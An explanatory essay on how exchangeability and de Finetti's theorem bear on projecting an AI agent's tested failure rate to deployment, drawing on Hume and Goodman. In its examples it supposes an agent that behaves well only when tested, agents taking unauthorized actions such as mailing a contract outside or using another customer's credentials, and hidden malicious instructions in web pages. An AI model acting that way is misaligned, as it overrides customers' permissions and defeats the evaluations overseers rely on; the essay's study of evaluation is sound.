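# Exchangeability, de Finetti's theorem and the projection of tested AI behavior to deployment

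## Stating the claim that a test is meant to support

Before a company releases an AI system, its staff test it on some cases and use the results to try to judge how it will behave in others, once other people use it. Exchangeability, a concept from probability theory, helps in assessing this inference. A sequence of outcomes is exchangeable for a person if reordering it does not change the probability she gives to the whole sequence. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985) put the concept at the center of his theory of probability. In the 1930s he published a theorem about the form that such beliefs must take, and so about what a person who holds them can learn from past outcomes.

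An *episode* is one complete case of use or testing, such as a conversation or an agent's task, and receives one score. *Deployment* is the use of the system after release, by the people and in the conditions that the claim covers.

Suppose a company has built an agent, meaning an AI system that acts through tools as well as producing text. The agent does office work and can read and change a customer's files, send e-mail and place orders. The company runs it through 3,000 test episodes, and it never takes an unauthorized action, meaning one that neither the customer nor the company has permitted. After release, the agent will handle 1,000,000 episodes. What can the company conclude about those episodes from the 3,000 tests?

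### From observed cases to unobserved ones

In philosophy, an inductive inference is a step from what people have observed to what they have not yet observed. The stock example comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, and Henderson uses it in *The Problem of Induction*. Loaves of a certain appearance have nourished people so far, so people expect the next such loaf to nourish them too.

Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, study inferences from the frequency of a property in a sample to the conclusion that its frequency in a larger domain is probably about the same. They let the reasoner add premises that make the inference reasonable, such as that the sample was random. The company's inference has this form, where the property is containing an unauthorized action, its frequency in the sample is 0 out of 3,000, and the larger domain is the million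 episodes to come.

Thorn and Schurz describe two conditions under which such a step is strongest. One is random sampling, where every possible group of 3,000 episodes has the same chance of becoming the sample. The other, which they call domain stability, is roughly that the objects' own properties do not depend on which of them someone picks. Random sampling is not enough without domain stability, because if objects were green only because someone had sampled them, even a random sample would mislead about the color of the rest. The company cannot take either condition for granted. Its staff wrote the test episodes before any customer had used the agent, so they did not draw them at random from the million. An agent that behaves well only in tests would also have produced the same 3,000 clean episodes.

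David Hume raised a more general doubt in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748). He allowed that past experience gives "direct and certain information" about the objects and the period it covered, but asked why anyone should extend it to other times, and to other objects that may be similar only in appearance. A demonstrative argument, like a proof in geometry, cannot justify the extension, because it works only where denying the conclusion is a contradiction, and we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature changes. For example, we can conceive of something that falls from the clouds and resembles snow in every other way but tastes of salt. An argument from experience cannot justify the extension either. Saying that the future will resemble the past because it always has done so assumes the resemblance in question. Hume did not want people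 to stop drawing such conclusions, and he thought that only a fool or a madman would dispute the authority of experience. As Henderson recounts, Hume attributed the inference to custom, the habit that repeated experience forms in the mind.

No amount of testing removes this difficulty, but one reply makes it manageable. Henderson points out that Hume's argument against demonstration applies to the conclusion that the next loaf *will* nourish, and does not rule out a demonstrative argument that it is *highly likely* to. Probability theory contains arguments of that kind, but each starts from an assumption about how observed and unobserved cases are related. Exchangeability is one such assumption. Mathematics determines what follows from it, but whether to make it for a given agent and test depends on what people know about the agent, the test and the customers.

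The philosopher Nelson Goodman went further and treated Hume's demand as a pseudo-problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), his reason was that deduction cannot meet the demand either. He thought the remaining problem was to work out which regularities are supported by their instances. His invented property "grue" (green if observed before a set time, otherwise blue) makes this hard, because the same emeralds count equally as evidence for incompatible predictions.

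### Frequencies, degrees of belief and i.i.d. outcomes

The word "probability" covers two kinds of number that are easy to confuse in a release meeting. One is a frequency, which is one count divided by another. Zero out of 3,000 is a frequency, and so is the fraction of the million episodes that will contain an unauthorized action. Nobody knows that fraction until the million episodes are over, and then only if someone has scored them all.

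A degree of belief is a person's confidence in a statement, on a scale from 0 to 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, epistemologists model states of opinion with subjective probability functions, which assign degrees of belief, and model learning as the updating of those functions. Two people can read the same test report, count the failures correctly, and still have different degrees of belief. The product manager is 99.9% sure that the next customer's episode will be clean. The security engineer is only 98% sure, because she knows that no test episode contained a hostile e-mail. The test frequency of 0 does not oblige either of them to treat a failure as impossible, and the release decision depends on how confident they are that the frequency in deployment will stay low enough.

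The usual way to get from the test frequency to that confidence is to assume that the outcomes are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Outcomes are i.i.d. if they share one probability distribution and carry no information about one another. Rolls of a single die are the textbook case. For the agent, the assumption means that every episode, before and after release, has the same probability *p* of containing an unauthorized action, whatever happened in the others. The probability of a clean test is then

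(1 − *p*)^3000.

If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in the test is about 5%, so the testers would very probably have seen at least one. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 74%. Such an agent would probably have passed, and the company should still expect about 100 unauthorized actions in the million.

Hume also asked what reasoning lets us draw a conclusion from a hundred uniform instances that we would not draw from one, when the hundred do not differ from the one. The same arithmetic partly answers him. If episodes are i.i.d., an agent that fails in a tenth of them has a 90% chance of getting through one without failing, but only about a 3 in 100,000 chance of getting through a hundred in a row. A hundred clean episodes are therefore much stronger evidence against that failure rate than one is. Hume would no doubt have asked what justifies the i.i.d. assumption.

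The i.i.d. assumption is strong, and deployment can break it. Outcomes are not identically distributed if customers bring harder tasks than the testers did. They are not independent if one cause affects many episodes, as when a thousand agents read the same web page on the same day and someone has hidden a malicious instruction in it. Someone who is certain of the value of *p* and holds the outcomes to be i.i.d. also learns nothing about the next episode from 3,000 clean ones, because she takes the outcomes to be independent. But the company runs the test because it does not know *p*. For the company, each clean episode is a small piece of evidence that *p* is low, and therefore evidence about the next episode. Exchangeability is weaker than the i.i.d. assumption and allows for this learning.

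### The four parts of a usable claim

Nobody can check "the model is safe" against a count of episodes. To make it checkable, the company has to specify an outcome, a system, a population of episodes, and a number of episodes or a period. Its claim might then read:

> The agent, with the model version, instructions and tools it had in the test, will take an unauthorized action in at most 100 of the first 1,000,000 episodes that paying customers start after release.

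This claim is much narrower than "safe". It leaves out bad advice, leaked data and anything else a customer might reasonably mean by the word, and the company would need a separate claim, with its own evidence, for each.

Testers need a rule for scoring whether the agent acted without authorization, and unclear cases make the rule hard to write. The agent might open a folder the customer never mentioned, try to place an order that the test environment blocks, or overstep and then honestly report what it did. Two testers who score these cases differently will get different counts from the same logs. The company must also be able to apply the rule after release, when no tester is watching. Otherwise, no one will know whether the claim was true.

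The system that customers deal with includes a particular model version, the company's standing instructions and a set of tools. If the company adds a payment tool after the test, the agent can fail in a way that no test episode could have contained. A new model version or rewritten instructions raise the same issue less visibly. After any such change, someone has to make a further argument, which may be good or bad, that the old 3,000 episodes still count as evidence about the new system.

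To define the population, the company has to decide who the customers are, what tasks and languages they bring, and whether they include people who try to trick the agent. Similarity between test tasks and real ones is weaker support than it seems. Hume remarked that nothing is so alike as eggs, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same. Even with a full description of the customers, the company still has to choose which set of cases to take the frequency from when predicting the next one. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

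The number of episodes matters because small rates add up. At a rate of one in 10,000, a million episodes would produce about 100 incidents. A claim that the agent will never take an unauthorized action is far more demanding. Under the i.i.d. assumption, an agent has an even chance of getting through a million episodes without one only if *p* is about 7 in 10 million. An agent with a hundred times that rate would still pass a test of 3,000 episodes about four times in five, so passing the company's test does little to show which of the two rates an agent has. The period also matters, because customers' habits change and attackers learn. A claim about the first month is therefore easier to defend than a claim about two years, even if the number of episodes is the same.

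### A found failure and a clean record

Suppose instead that in one test episode the agent had e-mailed a customer's contract to an outside address without permission. That episode would show that the system can do such a thing. Drawing this conclusion requires the logs and a check that the testers scored the episode correctly, but it doesn't require exchangeability or any assumption about how the test compares with deployment.

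The objection that the episode was artificial, and that no customer would ever put the agent in such a situation, is fair but concerns how often the failure would occur in deployment. Estimating that frequency requires the assumptions again. If the testers had found 12 failures in 3,000 episodes, a frequency of 0.4%, the same frequency over the million deployment episodes would give 4,000 failures. This projection holds only if test and deployment episodes are exchangeable. The test frequency would probably be higher than the deployment frequency if the testers had spent weeks looking for requests that make the agent fail, and it may well be lower if they had kept to short, friendly tasks.

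A clean test record supports a claim about untested episodes only if we assume something about how tested and untested episodes are related. Three thousand clean episodes are logically compatible with an agent that fails in every one of the next million, just as every snowfall so far is compatible with Hume's example of future snow that tastes of salt. Hardly anyone would believe this of a real agent, but that is because of what they already assume about the relation, which the clean record does not establish. With 30,000 clean episodes from the same set of tests, the company could be more confident about the agent's failure rate on tests like those, but it would know no more about how those tests compare with customers' work.

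On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing. *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*, a Reuters report by Sriram, Basil and Bueno Rebolledo, quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization". The report gives no failure counts. OpenAI would not have needed counts to establish that the model can overstep, but it would have needed them, along with something like exchangeability, to estimate how often customers would have seen it happen.

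To judge a claim of this kind, we first work out what exchangeability lets us infer. We then choose a property that can be projected and the class of cases, and decide which features of the test must persist in deployment. Before we can say what a passed test supports, we also need to ask whether the system can tell that it is in a test, draw test cases from real use, and check for departures from exchangeability.

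## Working out what exchangeability licenses

Suppose for now that the company regards its 3,000 test episodes and the million that customers will start as exchangeable. We can then calculate what the company should expect in deployment, given its clean test record. The answer depends heavily on what the company believed before testing.

### Sequences whose order does not matter

An episode is recorded as 1 if the agent takes an unauthorized action and 0 if it doesn't. Three episodes can turn out in eight ways, from 000 to 111. A tester's beliefs about them are exchangeable if she gives 001, 010 and 100 the same probability as one another, and does the same for 011, 101 and 110. She can give any probability to exactly one failure in three episodes, but she has to divide it evenly among the three sequences with one failure. For any fixed number of episodes, beliefs are exchangeable if the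 probability of a sequence depends only on how many 1s it contains.

Exchangeability implies that every episode, taken alone, has the same probability of failing, whether it is the fifth test or a customer's request a year later. A tester who expects a higher failure rate after release than before it therefore does not have exchangeable beliefs. She considers a passed test followed by a failed deployment episode more probable than a failed test followed by a successful deployment episode.

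Outcomes that are i.i.d. are always exchangeable, because a sequence with *k* failures in *n* episodes has probability *p*^k (1 − *p*)^(n−k) whatever order the failures come in. But exchangeable outcomes need not be i.i.d. Suppose the security engineer does not know which of two configurations of the agent she has. One fails in a tenth of episodes and the other in a thousandth, and she thinks them equally likely. For her, the first episode has a 5.05% chance of failing. If it does fail, she becomes almost sure that she has the worse configuration, and her probability that the next episode fails rises to 9.9%, so for her the outcomes are not independent. The order still makes no difference, though. For example, she gives a failure followed by a clean episode the same probability, 4.55%, as a clean episode followed by a failure.

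### The theorem and its proof

The engineer's belief is a mixture, meaning a weighted average of i.i.d. sequences, with half the weight on each configuration. De Finetti proved that every exchangeable belief about an endless two-outcome sequence has this form. As Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, state the theorem, a two-outcome sequence is exchangeable if and only if there is a probability distribution μ on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every *n*,

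P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫₀¹ p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) dμ(p),

where *k* is the number of failures among x₁ to xₙ. There is only one such μ for each exchangeable sequence. It is the *mixing distribution*, a probability distribution over possible long-run failure rates. The engineer's mixing distribution has two spikes, at 0.1 and 0.001. Someone with vaguer opinions would spread the weight over a whole range of rates. Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage later extended the theorem well beyond two outcomes, so it also covers graded scores.

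The formula also determines how such a person learns. After *k* failures in *n* episodes, she multiplies the weight on each rate *p* by p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), the probability of the sequence she saw if *p* were the rate, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. As the record grows, the weight concentrates around the observed frequency, if she initially gave some weight to rates near it. She reasons as if the agent had a constant but unknown failure rate, although we assumed only that order made no difference to her probabilities.

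*De Finetti's Gambit* (Schwarz 2025) sketches a short proof that follows Diaconis and Freedman (1980). Suppose the *n* outcomes are the first in a much longer sequence of *N* episodes, and let *K* be the number of failures in the whole sequence. The tester doesn't know *K* but has a probability for each value it could take. Given any particular *K*, exchangeability makes every arrangement of the *K* failures over the *N* places equally probable. The first *n* outcomes therefore behave like *n* balls drawn without replacement from an urn of *N* balls, of which *K* are red.

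We can count the arrangements. There are C(N, K) ways to place *K* failures in *N* places. If the first *n* outcomes are some particular sequence with *k* failures, the other *K* − *k* failures can fall anywhere in the remaining *N* − *n* places, which gives C(N−n, K−k) ways. Hence

P(x₁, …, xₙ | K) = C(N−n, K−k) / C(N, K).

The tester averages this over *K*, weighted by her own probabilities for *K*, to get the probability of the sequence itself. The calculation so far is exact.

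As *N* grows while *n* stays the same, the ratio above approaches p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), where *p* is the proportion *K*/*N*, because taking out a few balls hardly changes a large urn. In an urn of 10 balls with 2 red ones, the chance of drawing two reds in a row is 1 in 45, or 2.2%, compared with 4% if we put the first ball back before drawing again. In an urn of a million balls with 200,000 red ones, the two chances agree to four decimal places. As *N* grows, the tester's probabilities for the proportion *K*/*N* also converge to a limiting distribution, which is μ.

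The argument's one assumption besides exchangeability is that the tester's probability for the first *n* outcomes is the same whatever *N* is, so that learning how long the sequence will run gives her no information about how it begins. Schwarz points out that de Finetti started from infinite sequences, where this complication doesn't arise.

### Sequences of a fixed length

De Finetti's theorem can fail for a finite sequence. Suppose a tester knows that a colleague has planted a fault in exactly one of two episodes, but has no idea which. Writing 1 for a failure, she assigns P(01) = P(10) = 1/2, which is exchangeable. Gavalakis and colleagues, who credit the example to Diaconis, show that no mixture of i.i.d. sequences matches it. Her probability of two failures is zero, so any mixing distribution μ over the failure probability *p* must satisfy ∫ p² dμ = 0, which puts all the weight on *p*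 = 0. Her probability of two clean episodes is also zero, so μ must also satisfy ∫ (1 − p)² dμ = 0, which puts all the weight on *p* = 1 and contradicts the first condition.

In a mixture, one failure can only raise the probability of another or leave it unchanged, because it shifts weight toward the higher rates. For the tester with the planted fault, a failure in one episode rules out a failure in the other. She also could not add a third episode and keep her beliefs exchangeable, because every pair of the three would have to differ, and three outcomes with only two possible values cannot all differ.

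The gap between exchangeability and the i.i.d. assumption can remain large even in a long finite sequence. In *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, Vovk (2026) notes that someone with exchangeable beliefs can be certain in advance that 1,000 coin tosses will give exactly 500 heads. If the tosses are i.i.d., the probability of that result is at most about 2.52%, whatever the coin's bias. Andrey Kolmogorov objected to founding probability on infinite sequences because nobody ever observes one. Vovk replies that de Finetti's theorem does not require observing one. It requires only that observations arrive one after another with no end set in advance, and that exchangeability holds however long they go on.

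Diaconis and Freedman's *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980) bounds how far the start of a finite exchangeable sequence can be from a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. If the sequence has length *n* and each outcome has *c* possible values, the variation distance between the distribution of the first *k* outcomes and the nearest such mixture is at most 2*ck*/*n*. Examples in the paper show that the rate *k*/*n* cannot be improved. Variation distance here is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. When each outcome has two possible values, replacing the company's beliefs with the nearest mixture therefore changes the probability of any event by at most 2*k*/*n*. For 3,000 tests in a sequence of 1,003,000 episodes, this limit is about 0.6 percentage points.

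This is reassuring about the test as a whole but much less so about rare failures. The failure probabilities calculated below are only a few hundredths of a percentage point, so an error of 0.6 percentage points could swamp them. If we apply the bound to all 1,003,000 episodes at once, it places no limit on the error. The calculations therefore assume that the company would regard the episodes as exchangeable however long the deployment went on, which is fairly natural if nobody has set an end date.

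The bound also depends on how the company scores its tests. If the company records whole transcripts, with an unlimited number of possible outcomes, the 1980 bound becomes *k*(*k* − 1)/*n*. For 3,000 tests this is about 9. The distance can never exceed 2, so the bound excludes nothing.

### What 3,000 clean episodes imply

The simplest mixing distribution is the uniform one that Pierre-Simon Laplace used, in which every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally probable beforehand. The probability of *n* clean episodes in a row is then the average of (1 − *p*)^n over all rates *p*, which is 1/(*n* + 1).

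So the company's prior probability was 1/3,001 for 3,000 clean episodes and 1/3,002 for 3,001 clean episodes. Dividing the second by the first, we get a probability of 3,001/3,002 that the next episode after a clean test is clean, and 1/3,002 that it fails. Schwarz's *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction* uses the same reasoning to give a person who has seen 100 ravens, all of them black, a probability of about 0.99 that the next is black.

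By the same reasoning, the probability that all 1,000,000 deployment episodes are clean is 1/1,003,001 divided by 1/3,001, or 3,001/1,003,001, which is about 0.3%. Given these beliefs, the company should be almost certain that the agent will take at least one unauthorized action, and expect about 333.

Suppose instead that the agent acts through a permission system, and the engineer thinks there is an even chance that the system blocks every unauthorized action. She puts half of her prior weight on a rate of exactly zero and spreads the other half uniformly. An agent with a rate of zero is certain to pass the test, while under the uniform half, a clean test has a probability of only 1/3,001. A clean test therefore raises the weight on zero from 1/2 to 3,001/3,002, and the probability that the next million episodes are all clean is about 99.97%.

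Both beliefs are exchangeable and fully consistent with the record. The table adds three more exchangeable beliefs and shows what the company should think under each after 3,000 clean tests. The last column covers the company's claim of at most 100 unauthorized actions in the first million episodes.

| Beliefs before the test | Next episode fails | No failure in 1,000,000 | At most 100 failures in 1,000,000 |
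|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over all rates | 1 in 3,002 | 0.3% | 26% |
| Jeffreys prior (extra weight near 0 and near 1) | 1 in 6,002 | 5.5% | 56% |
| 1% on a rate of zero, the rest uniform | 1 in 94,000 | 97% | 98% |
| Half on a rate of zero, the rest uniform | 1 in 9 million | 99.97% | 99.98% |
| Half on a rate of one in a million, the rest uniform | 1 in 900,000 | 37% | 99.98% |

A prior weight of only 1% on a failure rate of zero raises the chance of a deployment with no failures from 0.3% to 97%. The increase depends on the engineer's prior opinion that a rate of zero is possible at all, though an outsider who saw only the last two figures in that row might credit the test. If she moves the half of her prior weight that she put on zero to a rate of one in a million, the chance of a deployment with no failures falls from 99.97% to 37%. The test cannot settle which of these rates she should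 believe, because an agent that fails once in a million episodes passes 3,000 of them 99.7% of the time. The claim about 100 failures is less sensitive to this choice, and its probability is 99.98% in both rows because either rate would satisfy it easily.

Statisticians often use a "noninformative" prior, one meant to express no opinion, hoping to keep such choices from affecting the result. But two standard examples, the uniform and Jeffreys priors, give probabilities of a spotless deployment that differ by a factor of 18. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002), which deals with events that are possible but have not yet occurred in the data, warns that different noninformative priors can give conflicting advice. It recommends being candid and building the prior from all the available information. For the company, that would mean writing down what it knows about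 the permission system and earlier versions of the agent, so that others can dispute it.

### Bounds that need no prior

Under any exchangeable belief, the probability that *n* episodes pass and the next one fails is at most 1/(*n* + 1). With 3,000 tests and one further episode, for example, there are 3,001 possible sequences with exactly one failure, one for each place the failure could occupy. Exchangeability gives them all the same probability. They are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and each has a probability of at most 1/3,001. One of them is the sequence in which all 3,000 tests pass and the next episode fails. The same argument works for any *n*. It uses no mixing distribution and does not require the sequence to continue beyond episode *n* + 1.

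The 1 in 3,001 bound applies to the joint probability that the test comes out clean and the agent then fails in the next episode. The company wants to know the conditional probability that the agent fails given a clean test. This equals the joint probability divided by the probability of a clean test, which may be small, so the conditional probability can exceed 1 in 3,001.

If an agent is known to fail once in 1,000 episodes, it has a 5% chance of passing the test, and the probability that it passes and then fails in the next episode is about 1 in 20,000, well within the bound. But once it has passed, its chance of failing in the next episode is still 1 in 1,000, three times the 1 in 3,001 suggested by the careless reading. The gap is larger for the tester with the planted fault. If she knows that exactly one of 3,001 episodes contains the fault, the probability that it is the last one is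 1 in 3,001. But after 3,000 clean episodes, she is certain that the next will fail.

The argument gives only a very weak bound for the whole deployment. If there is at least one failure in the 1,003,000 episodes, exchangeability implies that a randomly chosen failure falls in the deployment with probability 1,000,000/1,003,000, or about 99.7%. The probability that the test is clean and the deployment contains a failure is therefore at most 99.7%, and it equals that bound for a tester who is sure there is exactly one failure. Three thousand tests cannot rule out a failure among a million episodes unless the company has other reasons to think the rate is tiny.

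Conformal prediction, a method for attaching error margins to the output of any predictive model, however bad, also relies on exchangeability (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2026). Suppose the company has counted how many files the agent opened in each of 99 episodes and wants an upper limit for the next one. It sorts the 99 counts and takes the 90th smallest. If the 100 episodes are exchangeable, the new count is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at or below that limit.

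The bound for clean tests is a special case. Suppose each clean episode scores 0 and each failure scores 1. If 3,000 episodes pass and the next fails, the last score is strictly higher than all the others. Under exchangeability, this has a probability of at most 1/3,001. The guarantee in the files example is joint in the same way. The 90% is an average over everything that could have happened, including the other sets of 99 counts the company could have gotten, so it does not guarantee that rate for the customers who come after one particular set of counts.

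Vovk notes that conformal prediction can exclude a possible outcome only at an error level of at least 1/*N*, where *N* includes the new case. With 3,000 tests and one new episode, no conformal method can rule out a failure while keeping the chance of error below 1 in 3,001. The guarantee becomes much stronger if the company predicts each new episode in turn and adds its score to the record. If exchangeability holds however long the sequence grows, the errors at separate steps are independent, and over time the method goes wrong about as often as the company chose to allow. The company would need to score every deployment episode to have this guarantee.

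Doctors face the same problem with complications that have not happened yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple rule. After *n* operations without a given complication, with *n* above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/*n*. This limit is the complication rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing no complications in *n* operations. Solving (1 − *p*)^n = 0.05 gives *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For the company's 3,000 tests, the limit is 1 in 1,000. Reaching the 1 in 10,000 that the company's claim requires would take about 30,000 episodes without a failure.

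The 95% confidence level describes the method and is not the probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the rate were above 1 in 1,000, a clean test would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The confidence level and the probability happen to agree under a uniform prior, which probably encourages the confusion. For the engineer who put half her prior weight on a rate of zero, the probability that the rate is above 1 in 1,000 has fallen to about 1 in 60,000.

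Treating the limit as a cautious estimate can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose a second agent has failed 50 times in 100,000 tests. Its upper limit is about 1 in 1,600, lower than the first agent's 1 in 1,000, so a company that compares upper limits will release the second agent. But with a uniform prior for both, the second agent is more likely to fail in the next episode, with a chance of about 1 in 1,960 compared with 1 in 3,002 for the first. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns more generally that 95% limits adopted to be conservative may backfire when people use them in further predictions or decisions.

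### Whether the agent has a failure rate

De Finetti denied that the *p* in the calculations above is a fact about the agent that the company could discover. He held that probability exists only in people's beliefs, and he took his theorem to explain why we talk as if it existed outside them. Schwarz describes the difficulties that make this view attractive. If a coin's chance of heads were simply the proportion of heads, nobody could toss a fair coin an odd number of times. If the chance were instead a basic feature of the world, it would be hard to see how anyone could learn about it. Schwarz imagines God turning a dial to set a coin's chance of heads and then choosing how each toss lands. Any series of tosses is compatible with any setting other than 0 or 1, so it is unclear why we should infer the setting from the tosses.

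On de Finetti's view, there is no objective chance. Having an opinion about the chance is just having exchangeable opinions about the tosses, which μ summarizes, and the usual rule for learning from outcomes follows mathematically. Diaconis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms endorse this in a 2017 book, writing that "if we dispense with objective chance, nothing is lost" (quoted in Schwarz). In an earlier work, Skyrms called it a pragmatic reduction, one that reduces opinions about chance to other opinions rather than translating sentences about chance. On this view, when the product manager and the security engineer argue over the agent's failure rate, they are arguing over which sequences of outcomes to expect.

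Schwarz thinks that "nothing is lost" exaggerates. When scientists say that radium-227 has a half-life of 42 seconds, they do not mean that their own beliefs have a certain symmetry. A strict follower of de Finetti has to give up the statement or treat it as shorthand. Schwarz prefers a quasi-realist account, which keeps the ordinary ways of talking about chance but explains them through belief. He starts from a person's probabilities for outcomes and uses the theorem's formula to extend them to pairs of an outcome sequence and a chance value. People can then believe and assert claims about chance, and be mistaken about them. The extended beliefs give no reason to think that the half-life of radium would change if we changed our minds about it.

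He concedes that something still feels subjective, since a scientist with sufficiently strange symmetries in her beliefs could look at the same decays as everyone else and put the half-life at 42 years. His optional last step is to say that rationality requires a particular prior, or one from a particular set, which would mean she is making a mistake. De Finetti seems to have favored a more radically subjective reading.

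This affects what the manager and the engineer can say to each other about the table above, though it changes none of the figures. If the manager puts half his prior weight on a failure rate of zero and the engineer's prior is uniform, then after the same 3,000 clean episodes the manager gives a spotless deployment a 99.97% chance and the engineer gives it 0.3%. For de Finetti, neither need have made an error, but if we accept Schwarz's last step, at least one of them probably has, and it makes sense to ask which.

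### Whether beliefs ought to be exchangeable

Schwarz also doubts that a rational person would have exchangeable beliefs. In the blog post *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, he considers 20 coin tosses that come out HTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHT. Most people would expect heads next, because the coin seems to be alternating. He then rearranges the same ten heads and ten tails into THHTHTHHTTTHHTTHTHHT, after which heads and tails seem equally likely. Exchangeability rules out this difference. It requires the two sequences to be equally probable, and to remain so when an H is added to each, so the probability of heads on the next toss must be the same after both.

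The doubt is a practical one for software. Suppose the agent's login expires after every 5,000 episodes and it then uses another customer's credentials. Its failures would come at regular intervals, with the first occurring after the 3,000 clean tests had ended. An engineer who saw three or four failures could predict the next almost to the episode. Someone with exchangeable beliefs could not, because they would take into account only how many failures there had been, not when they happened.

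The blog post suggests a repair. A rational person might give some probability to each of a finite list of simple patterns, such as strict alternation. Conditional on none of them holding, her beliefs could still be a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. Schwarz leaves open whether defenders of de Finetti have this in mind.

In his later essay, Schwarz states outright that rational priors are not exchangeable. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a well-known candidate for an ideal prior, which gives higher probability to sequences that a short computer program can produce and has very few symmetries. Schwarz therefore looks for the source of exchangeability in our limitations. Fifty tosses have about 1.1 quadrillion possible outcomes, and no brain could store and update a separate probability for each. With exchangeable beliefs and a suitable mixing distribution, two numbers are enough, and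 learning from a toss means adding 1 to one of them. He conjectures that people store their beliefs in something like this form.

This plausibly explains why exchangeability comes so naturally to us, but it gives the company no reason to trust the assumption, because a belief that takes little memory to store can still be wrong about an agent whose login expires.

Skyrms's defense is that the symmetry need not be perfect. Related theorems hold for weaker symmetries, such as exchangeability within each of several kinds of case, and anyone whose beliefs have some such symmetry will expect past frequencies to continue. Schwarz answers that probability theory does not require anyone's beliefs to have it. Someone who is confident from the start that she will see 100 black ravens and then a white one violates no rule of probability, and after 100 black ravens she will expect a white one. Schwarz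 suspects that Skyrms would say she is irrational only from our point of view, which Schwarz regards as giving in to the skeptic about induction.

Exchangeability does not guarantee learning. Suppose someone gives equal probability to every possible sequence of black and white ravens. Schwarz points out that after seeing 100 black ravens, she will still think the next is as likely to be white as black. Her beliefs are exchangeable, but her mixing distribution in de Finetti's theorem puts all its probability on a rate of one half, so no evidence can change it.

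De Finetti's theorem assumes exchangeable beliefs about a sequence and describes their form, so it can't be used to show that a given sequence is exchangeable. Random sampling can justify the assumption in some cases, and statistical tests can provide evidence against it once there are deployment outcomes to compare. Before release, an engineer who expects hostile e-mail from customers but none from testers has a good reason to reject the assumption, and a manager who disagrees with her would have to argue about what customers are likely to send.

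## Choosing a property that can be projected

The company scored each test episode as clean or failed and considered whether its beliefs about those scores were exchangeable. It could have sorted the same episodes by another property, and beliefs that are exchangeable for one property are often not exchangeable for another. Two properties that both fit every test episode can support opposite predictions about deployment. Philosophers call a property *projectible* if its observed instances support expecting it in unobserved cases. Nelson Goodman, who raised the problem, found it very hard to define which properties are projectible.

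### Marbles, emeralds and entrenchment

*A Query on Confirmation* (Goodman, 1946) responded to recent attempts by Carl Hempel, Rudolf Carnap and others to define by formal rules how strongly evidence confirms a prediction. Goodman imagined drawing one marble a day from a bowl for 99 days, ending on VE Day, and finding every marble red. Anyone would expect the next one to be red too. He then introduced a predicate "S", which applies to a marble if it is red and drawn by VE Day, or not red and drawn later. All 99 marbles are S. Under the rules he was criticizing, they confirm that the hundredth marble will be S, and so not red, just as they confirm that it will be red. Nobody expects a marble of another color, but the formal rules do not explain why.

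The problem arises even without a date. Goodman got the same result by numbering the marbles and letting "S" mean "red and not marble 100, or not red and marble 100".

The paper's other example, which Hempel constructed, concerns how we divide up the evidence. A machine tosses up one ball a minute, and every third ball is red. After 96 tosses, we would confidently predict that the next three will be non-red, non-red and red. If we record each toss separately, the formal theory gives this prediction a support of only 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or about 15%. If we treat each group of three tosses as one object, all 32 objects have had the pattern "non-red, non-red, red", and the support is 1. Including more detail in the evidence does not solve the problem because, as Goodman pointed out, we could also treat 96 irregular tosses as a single object and predict, with a support of 1, that the next 96 will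 repeat them exactly. The company makes a similar choice when it decides to score single episodes. Failures caused by the expiring login then look like rare accidents, although grouping the episodes into blocks of 5,000 would show a fixed pattern.

In his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman replaced the marbles with emeralds and "S" with "grue" (green if observed before a set time, otherwise blue), and added a partner, "bleen", which swaps the colors. He argued that we can't dismiss grue just because its definition mentions time and observation, since that depends on which words we start with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define a green emerald as one that is grue if observed before the set time and bleen otherwise, so for her the definition of "green" would mention time and observation.

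Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. A predicate becomes entrenched when people use it in predictions and generalizations, and "green" has a much longer record of such use than "grue". He was trying to describe the practice of induction, and on his account the validity of an induction depends partly on how we have used our language.

Sober, in *No Model, No Inference*, finds it mysterious that people's use of a word should be evidence about emeralds. A statement of how entrenched a word is describes only past events, and he argues that no such description can favor one prediction over another. Suppes, in *Learning and Projectibility*, doubts that linguistic practice can be the basis of induction, because animals successfully project what they have learned without any language, and so do people when they walk downstairs or hit a backhand in tennis.

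Brian Skyrms is more sympathetic and thinks Goodman was broadly right that we should base present judgments of projectibility on earlier judgments and on how the earlier projections turned out. The company would therefore check whether the failure rates it measured before earlier releases held up afterward. Its test scores may well have little entrenchment of this kind, since a new agent often needs new tests.

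### Other reasons to prefer green

Neth (2025), in *Random Emeralds*, looks for a reason to think it improbable, before anyone has seen an emerald, that all emeralds are grue. Neth lists W. V. Quine and David Lewis among the earlier philosophers who found the difference between green and grue in the properties themselves. On this view, green is a natural property, meaning roughly that green things really resemble one another, whereas grue groups green and blue things arbitrarily. Lewis also thought that when we interpret other people charitably, we credit them with a bias toward believing that things are green rather than grue.

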